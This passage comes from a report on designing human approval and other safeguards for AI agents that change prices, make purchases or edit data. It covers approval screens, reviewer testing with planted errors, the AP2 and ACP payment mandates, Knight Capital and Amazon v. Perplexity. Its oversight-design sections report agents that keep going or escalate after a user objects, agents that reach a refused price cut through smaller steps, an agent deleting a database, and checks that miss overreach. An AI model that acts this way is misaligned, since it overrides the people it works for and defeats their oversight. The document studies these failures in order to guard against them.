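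Combining many steps into one plan also reduces the number of approval requests, but it can hide mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details. For example, a seller may rightly approve "mark down slow-moving lamps" without seeing the $2.80 price.

### Show the exact change

Many approval requests don show what the action will do. In 31 of the 290 reports about agents and files, the request showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that before-and-after previews are among the most informative displays, but that most approval requests in commercial products show one line of raw command. Lemkin would have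 faced the same problem if he had been asked to approve the command that deleted his database.

For a price change, the useful facts fit on a phone screen. The table shows what a seller might see for the intended lamp markdown and for the one with the misplaced decimal point.

| The request shows | Intended change | Wrong change |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $40.00 → $28.00 | $40.00 → $2.80 |
| Difference | −30% | −93% |
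| Lamps affected | 300 | 300 |
| Revenue given up if all of them sell | $3,600 | $11,160 |
| Lowest price in the past year | $34.00 | $34.00 |
| Last chance to undo it | When the first order ships | When the first order ships |

The shop's software should fill in these lines from its own records, because an agent that is wrong about the number of lamps will repeat the error in the request. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls for the reviewer to have an independent basis for judgment. The last line follows *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, which suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can recover from the action.

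Reviewers should see the agent's explanation after the figures, if at all, because it can persuade them to make a bad decision. When participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the input to Claude Code's automatic check so that they can't lead the check to a bad decision.

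A clearer display alone isn't enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their answers weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily miss a modest improvement in accuracy, but the results suggest that a firm shouldn't assume a new approval screen works because reviewers like it or finish sooner.

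Reviewers therefore need to see the figures that would reveal the errors the agent is likely to make. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study needed to try a refund, and no amount of general checking replaced that. A price reviewer needs last month's price to catch an error that grows a little every day, and the product's cost to catch a sale at a loss.

### Let the approval lapse when the terms change

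At nine in the evening, a seller approves cutting the price of its lamps from $40 to $28 because a rival has just reduced its own to $29. The agent is busy and applies the change at six the next morning. By then the rival has sold out, so the reason for the approval no longer holds and the seller could have kept the price at $40.

To prevent this, the software can store the terms the person approved, such as the product, the old and new prices and the number of items, along with an expiry time. Just before the change takes effect, it compares the stored terms with the current ones. If they differ or the approval has expired, the agent has to ask again. In this example, a two-hour expiry time would have been enough. For a shopping agent, the stored terms would include the seller, the total with delivery and the return conditions, so that approval of a $400 watch wouldn't cover the same watch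 at $460.

ConLeash, the system tested with 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), works on a related principle. According to Yan, it reuses an earlier approval only when the tool is the same and its inputs are within specified limits.

An automatic check can easily read an approval too broadly. Anthropic's records show that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the check took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Storing the exact terms of each approval leaves much less room for that kind of misreading.

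If approvals lapse too easily, people will again receive too many requests. A drafter can set a tolerance, such as 1% of the price, and let an approval stand when a change clearly favours the person who gave it. A shopper who agreed to pay $400 for a watch doesn't need to be asked again if the price drops to $390.

### Give the reviewer time, knowledge and the power to refuse

Careful review takes time. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that reviewers would catch a missed defect if they had five more minutes. An employee who has to approve 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks.

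A reviewer's knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. In the same study, beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though the exact figures are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. To review price changes, a firm should therefore look first for someone who knows the products and their margins.

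Doctors' responses to a more specific kind of alert also suggest that knowledge affects decisions. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings (63%) about a type of painkiller, triggered by the patient's genes. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken that type of painkiller before and, the counts imply, 96% when the patient hadn't. The doctors were evidently using information about the patient, although the figures don't show whether their decisions were right.

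People may also notice different errors from the ones software finds. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents introduced. But the agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person also checked whether the results made physical sense. In a shop, software can compare numbers faster than a person can, so the reviewer's time may be better spent judging whether a half-price sale makes sense the week before Christmas.

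A reviewer's refusal also has to stop the action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents involving agents, reports that in 25 of 42 cases where a user's attempt to intervene failed, the agent continued or even escalated after the user had objected. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a person refuses a permission request. If a seller rejects a 30% price cut and the agent responds with two cuts of 16%, the price still falls by 29.4%, and the refusal has achieved almost nothing. The software should block the result that the seller refused, however the agent tries to reach it.

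An employee may also have the power to refuse in theory but not in practice. If a manager asks why sales are down every time the employee holds up a markdown, and never asks about the bad ones that went through, the employee will soon approve nearly everything. It helps to let reviewers refuse without proving the agent wrong and pass doubtful cases to someone more senior.

A firm could keep reviewers' skills up by having them set some prices before seeing the agent's suggestions. This takes longer than approving a suggestion, but it also produces an independent price to compare with the agent's.

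### Plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches

Airports already test baggage screeners during ordinary work by adding pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of real luggage, a method called threat image projection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that screeners who spot one of these pictures learn immediately that it was a test, and that those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the method also shows screeners threats more often and gives them feedback they almost never get from real luggage.

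*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies that use AI agents in their own work. The companies would plant flaws, such as a hidden way into a program, throughout the agents' activity and report the share that neither automatic monitors nor people caught. Because the flaws could appear anywhere, the test would also reveal errors that never reached a reviewer.

A shop could do it in six steps.

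1. Collect real mistakes the agent has made, and add others that would be expensive, such as a misplaced decimal point or a price in the wrong currency.
2. Insert a few into the reviewer's normal requests, at irregular intervals.
3. Make sure that the software discards a planted change even if the reviewer accepts it.
4. Tell the reviewer the result immediately.
5. Check some of the genuine refusals as well, to count correct changes that the reviewer stopped by mistake.
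6. Reduce the workload, improve the screen or change the reviewer if the catch rate is too low, and then test again.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If the reviewer catches 12, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. That range is enough to justify reviewing the bulk price change, where review is worthwhile if it catches more than roughly 10% of errors. But twenty errors are too few to show that a reviewer who catches 14 is better than one who catches 12.

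A shop that makes one bulk change a week and plants an error in every tenth request would need almost four years to collect 20 results. It would do better to test the reviewer in separate sessions, using old catalogue changes with errors added to some of them. The reviewer will probably be more careful in these sessions than in normal work, so the shop should expect the results to overstate how many errors the reviewer usually catches.

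Feedback may improve performance as well as measure it. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects the programmers fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They were no more likely than before to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, since the study had no comparison group without feedback.

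The benefit may fade quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, compared with one of 11 when an error-free task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, but it gives a shop some reason to spread planted errors through the month instead of holding one annual test.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* warns that planted errors test only for the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant. A reviewer may catch every misplaced decimal point and never notice that the agent has matched a lamp's price to that of a different lamp. New kinds of errors found through audits or customer complaints should be added to the next round of planted errors.

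### Signs that review has stopped working

Most organizations won't test their reviewers every week. Their ordinary records can still show when something needs a closer look, although every warning sign could have an innocent explanation.

Very fast decisions are the easiest sign of careless review to spot. Someone who approves a 200-product price change in four seconds hasn't read it. But participants in Yan's study who reviewed every action spent only about eight seconds on each and still blocked most of the unwanted ones, and a reviewer can reject a one-penny price for a video game even faster. A useful check therefore compares the time spent on a request with the minimum time needed to read it.

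When a reviewer refuses almost nothing, the reviewer may not be checking carefully, or the agent may be making very few mistakes. A team can tell which by auditing a sample of approved changes. If 5% of the sample was wrong and the reviewer has refused no changes in a month, the review isn't catching errors.

It is also worrying if reviewers' decisions don't vary with what they are reviewing. They should normally take longer over a $10,000 change than a $10 one, and refuse more often after an update that makes the agent worse. A reviewer who clears 60 requests in the last ten minutes of every shift is probably just trying to empty the queue. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to compare decisions on the first and last requests of a session as well.

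More typing isn't necessarily a sign of better review. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers who fixed the hidden defect spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish success from failure, and eye movements weren't reliable either, so the study doesn't give employers a good reason to put sensors on reviewers.

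Another sign is that reviewers rely on the same evidence every time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that some software developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. A seller might similarly approve every price with a green mark beside it. If the mark means only that the price is above cost, it won't catch a price that is ten times too high.

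### Responsibility without control

An approval step records who approved an action. If an employee approves the $2.80 lamps, the shop can show that a person made the final decision. That record may be accurate but still unfair to the employee, for example if the request was their 390th that day and the screen displayed only a product number and "update price".

In 2022, Ben Green made a broader version of this criticism about policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people often can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look acceptable while shifting responsibility away from those who chose the system. The newer experiments support his first point under some conditions, especially long sessions and uninformative requests. But people caught around half of the errors under better conditions, so the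 experiments don't support a general claim that human review is useless.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual summaries of an agent's steps create an "illusion of accountability". Dissanayake and colleagues similarly conclude that final approval can leave users formally responsible for work they don't understand well enough to judge. This risk is greater with agents, which let people produce work beyond their own expertise. For example, a shop owner who reads no German can approve 200 German product descriptions in an afternoon.

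Whether blame is fair depends on what the reviewer could have done. A reviewer who approved the lamps without looking bears some responsibility if they had the facts, knowledge, time and power to stop the change. If the reviewer lacked any of these, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the review step or set the workload.

For a seller working alone, these may be the same person. Depop's terms make sellers responsible for checking AI-written listings. That is reasonable for someone who posts a few coats a week and can read each description in a minute. It is less reasonable if the marketplace's own tool encourages the seller to post 500 listings at once and hides the details behind an "accept all" button.

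A rule that requires only human approval allows a firm to comply by giving one employee an impossible job. A better rule would make the firm responsible to customers and other outsiders for the errors its reviewers approve. It would also require the firm to record how many requests reviewers receive, how much time they have and how many planted errors they catch. The firm would then have a reason to make the review work, and an employee accused of carelessness could use the records to show that nobody could have done the job properly.

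## Using limits, undo and advance authorization instead

A shop can prevent many of its agent's mistakes without a person approving each action. For example, software can reject a bad price or delay it long enough for someone to cancel it. The shop can also approve a class of actions beforehand. Each method misses some errors that another would catch, so most shops will need more than one.

### Limits and narrow access

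An automatic limit rejects any number outside a set boundary. A price floor of $20 stops the $2.80 lamps every time, and a spending cap of $2,000 a day stops an agent from ordering 500 kettles for $9,000. But the floor doesn't catch a wrong price above $20, such as when the agent enters $21 and the seller meant to charge $28.

A cap on total spending can also miss a badly wrong price. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the US securities regulator's rule for stockbrokers, describes someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders cost $4,000, so a spending cap treats them alike. Comparing the price entered with the current market price would reveal the mistake. A shop that caps its agent's total spending should therefore cap the price per item too.

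If a cap counts only completed payments, an agent can place ten orders before the first payment appears. The SEC tells brokers to count each order as soon as they enter it, because losses can build up very quickly. It also lets a broker split a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges, provided that unused money on one exchange doesn't raise the limit on another. A seller on five marketplaces could split an agent's budget the same way. This leaves some of the budget unused, but no marketplace has to know what the agent has spent elsewhere.

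Narrow access rights make certain actions impossible for an agent. An agent that can change prices but not bank details can't redirect the shop's payouts, whatever instructions it receives. It can still misuse the rights it has, and someone has to keep those rights up to date. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated part of a computer, as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

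### Delay and undo

With a cancel window, the software announces a change and makes it later unless someone objects. For example, the agent could announce the lamp markdown at four in the afternoon and apply it at six. If the seller is too busy to respond, the change goes ahead whether it is good or bad, and a window between two and four in the morning doesn't protect a seller who is asleep.

A shop can also delay only the part of an action it can't reverse. After a large price cut, the new price could appear immediately while the warehouse holds the first orders until morning. If the price was wrong, the shop can cancel those orders before they ship. Buyers would still be disappointed, and some valid orders would arrive a day late.

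An undo button that restores the last accepted price is cheap and worth having, but it helps only once somebody has noticed the error.

### Small first steps and automatic stops

In a staged rollout, the agent changes a few products first and the rest later. If it reprices 20 of 1,000 products today and uses the wrong currency for every product, the error will be visible in those 20. If only one product in 200 is wrong, the first 20 have about a 10% chance of including an error. A person or an automated check has to review the first batch before the second goes ahead.

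An automatic stop is triggered by results instead of proposals. Suppose software pauses sales of any product that gets ten orders in ten minutes. At 60 orders an hour, the $2.80 lamps would stop selling after about ten minutes, with $252 lost instead of $7,560. The stop would miss a price that is too high, because that reduces orders. It would also pause sales of a lamp that had just become popular, so the trigger should be well above the order rate on an ordinary busy day.

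### Checking a sample, or only the doubtful actions

Logs let a person check some actions afterwards. If an agent makes 1,000 price changes a day, five of them wrong, someone who reads 20 at random each day has about a 10% chance of seeing an error on a given day and about a 95% chance of seeing at least one over 30 days. Sampling therefore suits faults that recur and do little damage each time, but it is nearly useless against a single disaster.

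Software can also check every action and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which checks each action before it runs and is meant to catch destructive ones, such as deleting many files. Anthropic has since made this mode the default on several plans and says it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic also reports that, among business customers who adopted the mode, its users complete about 25% more code changes. Those users may already have been more productive, and completing more changes doesn't necessarily mean doing more useful work.

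A similar check could make it worthwhile to review the shop's small price changes. Reviewing all 1,000 changes a day saved $120 but cost about $270, including losses from good changes the reviewer refused. Suppose the check flags four of the five wrong changes and 1% of the right ones. The reviewer then gets about 14 requests a day, which cost less than $4 in total. If the reviewer still catches 60% of the errors shown, the shop saves $96 a day before that cost.

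These rates are invented, and a shop would have to measure its own. If the check uses the same incorrect product cost as the agent, it will probably approve the agent's incorrect prices.

### Recording permission in a signed mandate

A seller who allows an Amazon workflow to cut prices within set limits is already using advance authorization. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open technical standard for purchases made by AI agents. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that today's payment systems are built on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy". When an agent pays instead, a merchant can't easily verify what the buyer allowed.

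AP2 records the buyer's authorization in a mandate, a statement signed digitally so that any later change can be detected. A checkout mandate describing the goods goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate authorizing the payment goes to the companies that handle it. The buyer approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software, so that the agent's language model can't fake her consent.

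The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two modes. If the buyer is present, she sees the finished order with its exact price and signs "closed" mandates for that order alone, which is an ordinary approval step. If she will be absent, she signs "open" mandates that set conditions. When the agent later finds an order that seems to meet them, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The merchant and payment companies must then check the order against her conditions using conventional code, not a language model.

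### Buying shoes below $80

Suppose a pair of running shoes costs $110, and a shopper tells her agent, "Buy these shoes if they fall below $80." Under AP2, the purchase could go like this:

1. The agent repeats the request back to her. The trusted surface shows the conditions: one pair of this model in size 9, from one named shop, for a total of at most $79.99, by Sunday night.
2. She confirms with her fingerprint, which creates the two open mandates. They name the agent's key, so another program can't use them.
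3. At three on Thursday morning, the price drops to $72, with $5 for delivery. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the order, committing itself to the shoes and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for the $77 order.
5. The company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against her conditions and releases a token that lets the shop charge the card.
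6. The shop checks the model, size and quantity. Its payment processor checks the payment mandate and takes the money.
7. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

AP2's *Flow Examples* also lets the merchant or wallet interrupt this process and ask the buyer to approve the finished order, even though she authorized the purchase in advance.

The shopper probably meant the $79.99 to cover only the shoes, but v0.2's amount range applies to the whole payment. If the shoes drop to $76 and delivery costs $7, the total is $83 and the purchase fails. If the agent allows for delivery by setting the maximum at $90, it could buy the shoes for $88 with free delivery. The conditions v0.2 defines for goods cover the shop, the items and the quantity, but not a maximum price per item, although developers can define new conditions.

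The AP2 documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the amount range in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. Software that confused cents with dollars could read 7999 cents as $7,999. The shopper would rely on the trusted surface to show her the right figure and on everyone else to interpret it the same way.

### What the mandate proves in a dispute

If the shopper later complains, the mandates and receipts show what she allowed, what the shop offered and what the agent accepted, which settles some complaints quickly. If the wallet approved a $95 payment, it failed to enforce her limit. If the signed order says size 9 and a size 10 arrives, the shop sent the wrong shoes.

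A mistake in the open mandate is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent entered the code for the children's version of the shoe, and the shopper confirmed it without noticing. Every later check would succeed, and the records would show that she had authorized the purchase, but not whether the screen had made the difference clear. AP2 treats the records as evidence but doesn't specify how to handle disputes, so a card network or a court would still have to decide who pays.

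AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page manipulates an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the buyer's conditions to limit harm. A dishonest listing might lead the agent to choose poorly among the permitted shoes, but not to spend $500.

The protection against repeated purchases looks weaker. The agent is responsible for not reusing a single-purchase mandate unless the first attempt has failed, even though AP2 treats the agent as an attacker. The documentation allows payment companies to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to. If they don't, the shopper could end up with two pairs for $154.

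### Adoption, and OpenAI and Stripe's alternative

AP2 is still new. Its first version focused on purchases made while the buyer is present, and v0.2 added purchases made while the buyer is absent. According to the unofficial site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026), Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards. Companies including Google, OpenAI, Mastercard and Visa chair the groups that now develop it.

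PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch of AP2, including American Express, PayPal and Etsy. Their support doesn't mean shoppers can use AP2 at all of them. According to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu, availability in Europe depends on payment companies and merchants adding it to their systems. A drafter who wants to accept mandates in place of approval should first find out whether the companies involved check them.

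OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released a rival standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), that same month. Its first use kept the buyer present. Stripe says a ChatGPT user who is ready to buy sees a checkout inside the chat and pays there. ACP's *Delegated Payment Spec* makes the resulting authorization single-use, with preset allowances. Under OpenAI's *Key concepts*, the merchant then assesses the risk and accepts or declines the order. That decision protects the merchant but doesn't show whether the buyer chose the right shoes.

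With this checkout, an agent that found the shoes for $77 at three in the morning would have to wait for the shopper. She would see the real order before paying, but the sale might be over by then. ACP has since grown, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists a component that lets agents act on a buyer's behalf with a business. xpay's *ACP*, a software vendor's guide, dates the stable version to April 17, 2026, while Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained*, another vendor's guide, refers to a "production retreat". Neither guide is strong evidence, but together they are a reason not to assume that an up-to-date specification is widely used.

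### When people are too slow

A seller can often wait until morning to approve a price cut, but stockbrokers' software trades much too fast to wait for human approval. On August 1, 2012, a fault that lasted about 45 minutes cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software update. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, where incoming orders then activated old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, almost 1,500 a second.

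Nobody could have approved those trades one by one. But Knight had versions of several safeguards described above, and all of them had gaps.

| Safeguard | What Knight had | Why it didn't prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | It installed the code on a few servers at a time | Nobody noticed that one server had been missed |
| Automatic messages | Its systems sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened | Staff didn't usually read emails of this kind |
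| Price limit | It capped orders at 9.5% from the best market price | The cap didn't apply to these orders, which arrived before the opening |
| Position limit | It set $2 million for the account where the unwanted trades collected | Exceeding the limit didn't stop the software |
| Human supervision | Senior staff watched the positions grow | Their screen gave no alerts, didn't show the limits and lagged in heavy trading |
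| Undo | Staff removed the new code | They removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse |

The missed server is a point in favour of approval. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the installation, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident. Checking eight servers is a small, infrequent task that a person can do well.

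Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The SEC says these financial controls must be automatic and work before an order reaches the market. The rule doesn't require anyone to approve individual orders.

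People choose each customer's limit after looking at its business, finances and trading patterns, and surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, says that regular testing forms the basis for that certification. Knight's first review mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order-routing software malfunctioned.

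The comparison between brokers and online shops is limited. When a shop sells 60 lamps an hour, a person has time to step in, if someone is awake. Brokers can also compare each order with a current market price, which may not exist for a second-hand watch.

### What limits don't foresee

People who favour approval can point out that Knight had a price limit but no working limit on the number of orders, which was the problem. Limits catch only the errors that someone thought of, while a person can notice something odd without having predicted it.

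An action can also be within every limit and still be wrong for the customer. The $77 shoes might arrive after the race she needed them for, or the sale price might rule out returns. In the booking test by Zhou and colleagues, the 40°C hot tub could have been within budget and still dangerous for a pregnant client. Another condition could rule out each of these problems, but nobody can list every possible problem in advance.

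This is a good argument for showing people some orders before they pay, though it assumes that they will notice the problem. Yan's participants let through about 40% of the actions that went too far, and Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands. A shopper who gets an approval request at three in the morning may not do much better. She may well decide better when she sets the conditions in advance, because she is awake and thinking about the shoes she wants.

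The choice depends largely on how well she can say beforehand what she would refuse. If she has already tried on the shoes, a model, size, maximum price and delivery date cover most of what matters. If she asks for "a nice present for my sister", such limits cover very little, and she should see the order first. AP2 makes a similar distinction by letting merchants ask for confirmation when a request doesn't name a specific product.

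The table lists common actions, with a suggested main safeguard for each and a second measure to cover that safeguard's most likely gap. An organization with unusually high stakes or an agent that performs poorly should be stricter.

| Action | Main safeguard | What to add | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of bank details | Per-action approval | Narrow access rights | It is rare, and a mistake can cost every payout |
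| Deletion of live data | Per-action approval | A backup that someone has tested | The loss may be permanent |
| Purchase from a vague request | Per-action approval | A spending cap | The buyer can't list everything she would refuse |
| New prices for the whole catalogue | Per-action approval, once for the batch | A price floor and a staged rollout | One review covers many possible errors |
| Purchase of a named item below a set price | Advance authorization | An expiry date and a limit of one purchase | The buyer can state what matters beforehand |
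| Price cut in response to a rival at night | Advance authorization | A price floor and an automatic stop | Waiting until morning defeats the purpose |
| Small refund | Automatic limit on each refund and on the daily total | Sampled review | Each loss is small, but many could add up |
| Small price change | Automatic limits | Approval of doubtful changes only | Reviewing every change costs more than it saves |
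| Orders sent faster than people can read | Automatic limits before each order | Approval of the limits and of software updates | People can check the system but not each order |
| Routine stock update | Later review | An automatic stop on large jumps | Errors are common enough to sample and easy to correct |
| Correction of a product description | Later review | Approval if it changes safety information | The seller can usually undo it, but a missing allergy warning could hurt someone |

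## Settling whose approval counts

A shopper who authorizes her AI agent to buy running shoes for $77 has agreed to spend her own money. She can't agree on the shop's behalf to sell them, or on a marketplace's behalf to let the agent use its site. A purchase by an agent can therefore involve three approvals, and a rule that requires one doesn't ensure the other two.

| Who approves | What they agree to | What their approval can catch | What it can't catch |
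|---|---|---|---|
| The customer or seller who instructs the agent | This order, or this price | The wrong size, or lamps listed at $2.80 | A product the merchant has stopped selling |
| The merchant on the other side | To supply the goods on these terms | An out-of-date price or an empty shelf | An order the buyer didn't want |
| The platform | To the agent's access | An agent that overloads the site or mishandles passwords | A mistake in any single order |

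When a shop runs its own website, the merchant and the platform are the same company. On Amazon they are often separate companies, which may disagree. A seller with 300 lamps to clear might welcome an order from an agent that Amazon has blocked.

### Amazon sues Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet. The browser's optional agent, the Assistant, can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that about a year earlier, Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop using agents on its site, and that Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon also told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products wouldn't have permission. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

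Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged that Perplexity disguised the Assistant as a human user and covertly entered customers' private accounts.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorized the access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* says she considered it irrelevant whether customers had let the Assistant into their own accounts. According to Mondaq, her order barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data the agents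 had collected.

Perplexity appealed, and two judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suspended the order. This let Comet keep shopping during the appeal. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported the suspension on March 17.

### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction. The court's reasoning depends on how the Assistant works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes in detail. Suppose a shopper asks the Assistant to find a desk lamp.

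1. The browser on her own computer fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in her browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers choose the clicks but never communicate with Amazon directly. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the court read "whoever" as a person or company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't be the one gaining access. The court concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon, using the Assistant to help her.

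Amazon objected that Perplexity's servers are hardly passive, since they direct every step. Perplexity compared the Assistant to browser autofill for saved addresses. That comparison seems generous because autofill doesn't choose what to buy, but the court held that Perplexity's servers did not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and returning instructions.

It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computer systems, shoppers who helped it do so might have committed a crime too.

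The judges found that Amazon had offered little evidence of harm. They considered its argument that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product weak and abstract. According to Bristows' *Agentic AI*, they also called its cybersecurity argument "weak" because Amazon had offered limited evidence for it. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction, on the other hand, "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

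The court didn't decide whether a customer's consent overrides a website's refusal. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that once the judges had found no access by Perplexity, they didn't need to decide whether access was authorized. They also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be accessing the site.

Suppose two shoppers give the same instruction and check the same order before paying. One uses an agent in the browser on her laptop, and the other uses an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts Amazon from there. Both shoppers have consented in the same way, but the second agent's developer faces a greater risk under the CFAA. The decision is therefore much more useful to developers choosing how to build an agent than to a drafter deciding whose approval should count.

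### What has happened since August

On August 19, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court turned down Amazon's latest bid on September 10.

Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the lower court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon now says that Perplexity's own servers contradict what the company told the Ninth Circuit. That accusation could matter a great deal because the August decision relied on a particular account of which computers contact Amazon.

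At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim might be viable, the one about tinkering by Perplexity's employees (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). If the company's own staff used Amazon's site to work on the agent, Perplexity would find it harder to argue that only its customers used it. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on December 1 that the judge had cut parts of the amended suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

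### What contracts can still do

In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon may therefore forbid agents by contract even where the CFAA doesn't help it. But IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that those terms bind shoppers, not companies like Perplexity.

In comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman worries that people could expose themselves to legal claims if they don't research their permission to use each site. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a site owner who has clearly refused, and he thinks owners will claim more control than they need. A marketplace has little to gain from suing its own customers, so it seems more likely to close their accounts or block the software.

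A contract is easier to enforce against a software company that has itself accepted the terms. hiQ, a firm that collected data from LinkedIn profiles, won an important ruling under the CFAA in 2022. But according to Ropes & Gray, a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

### Has the customer already consented?

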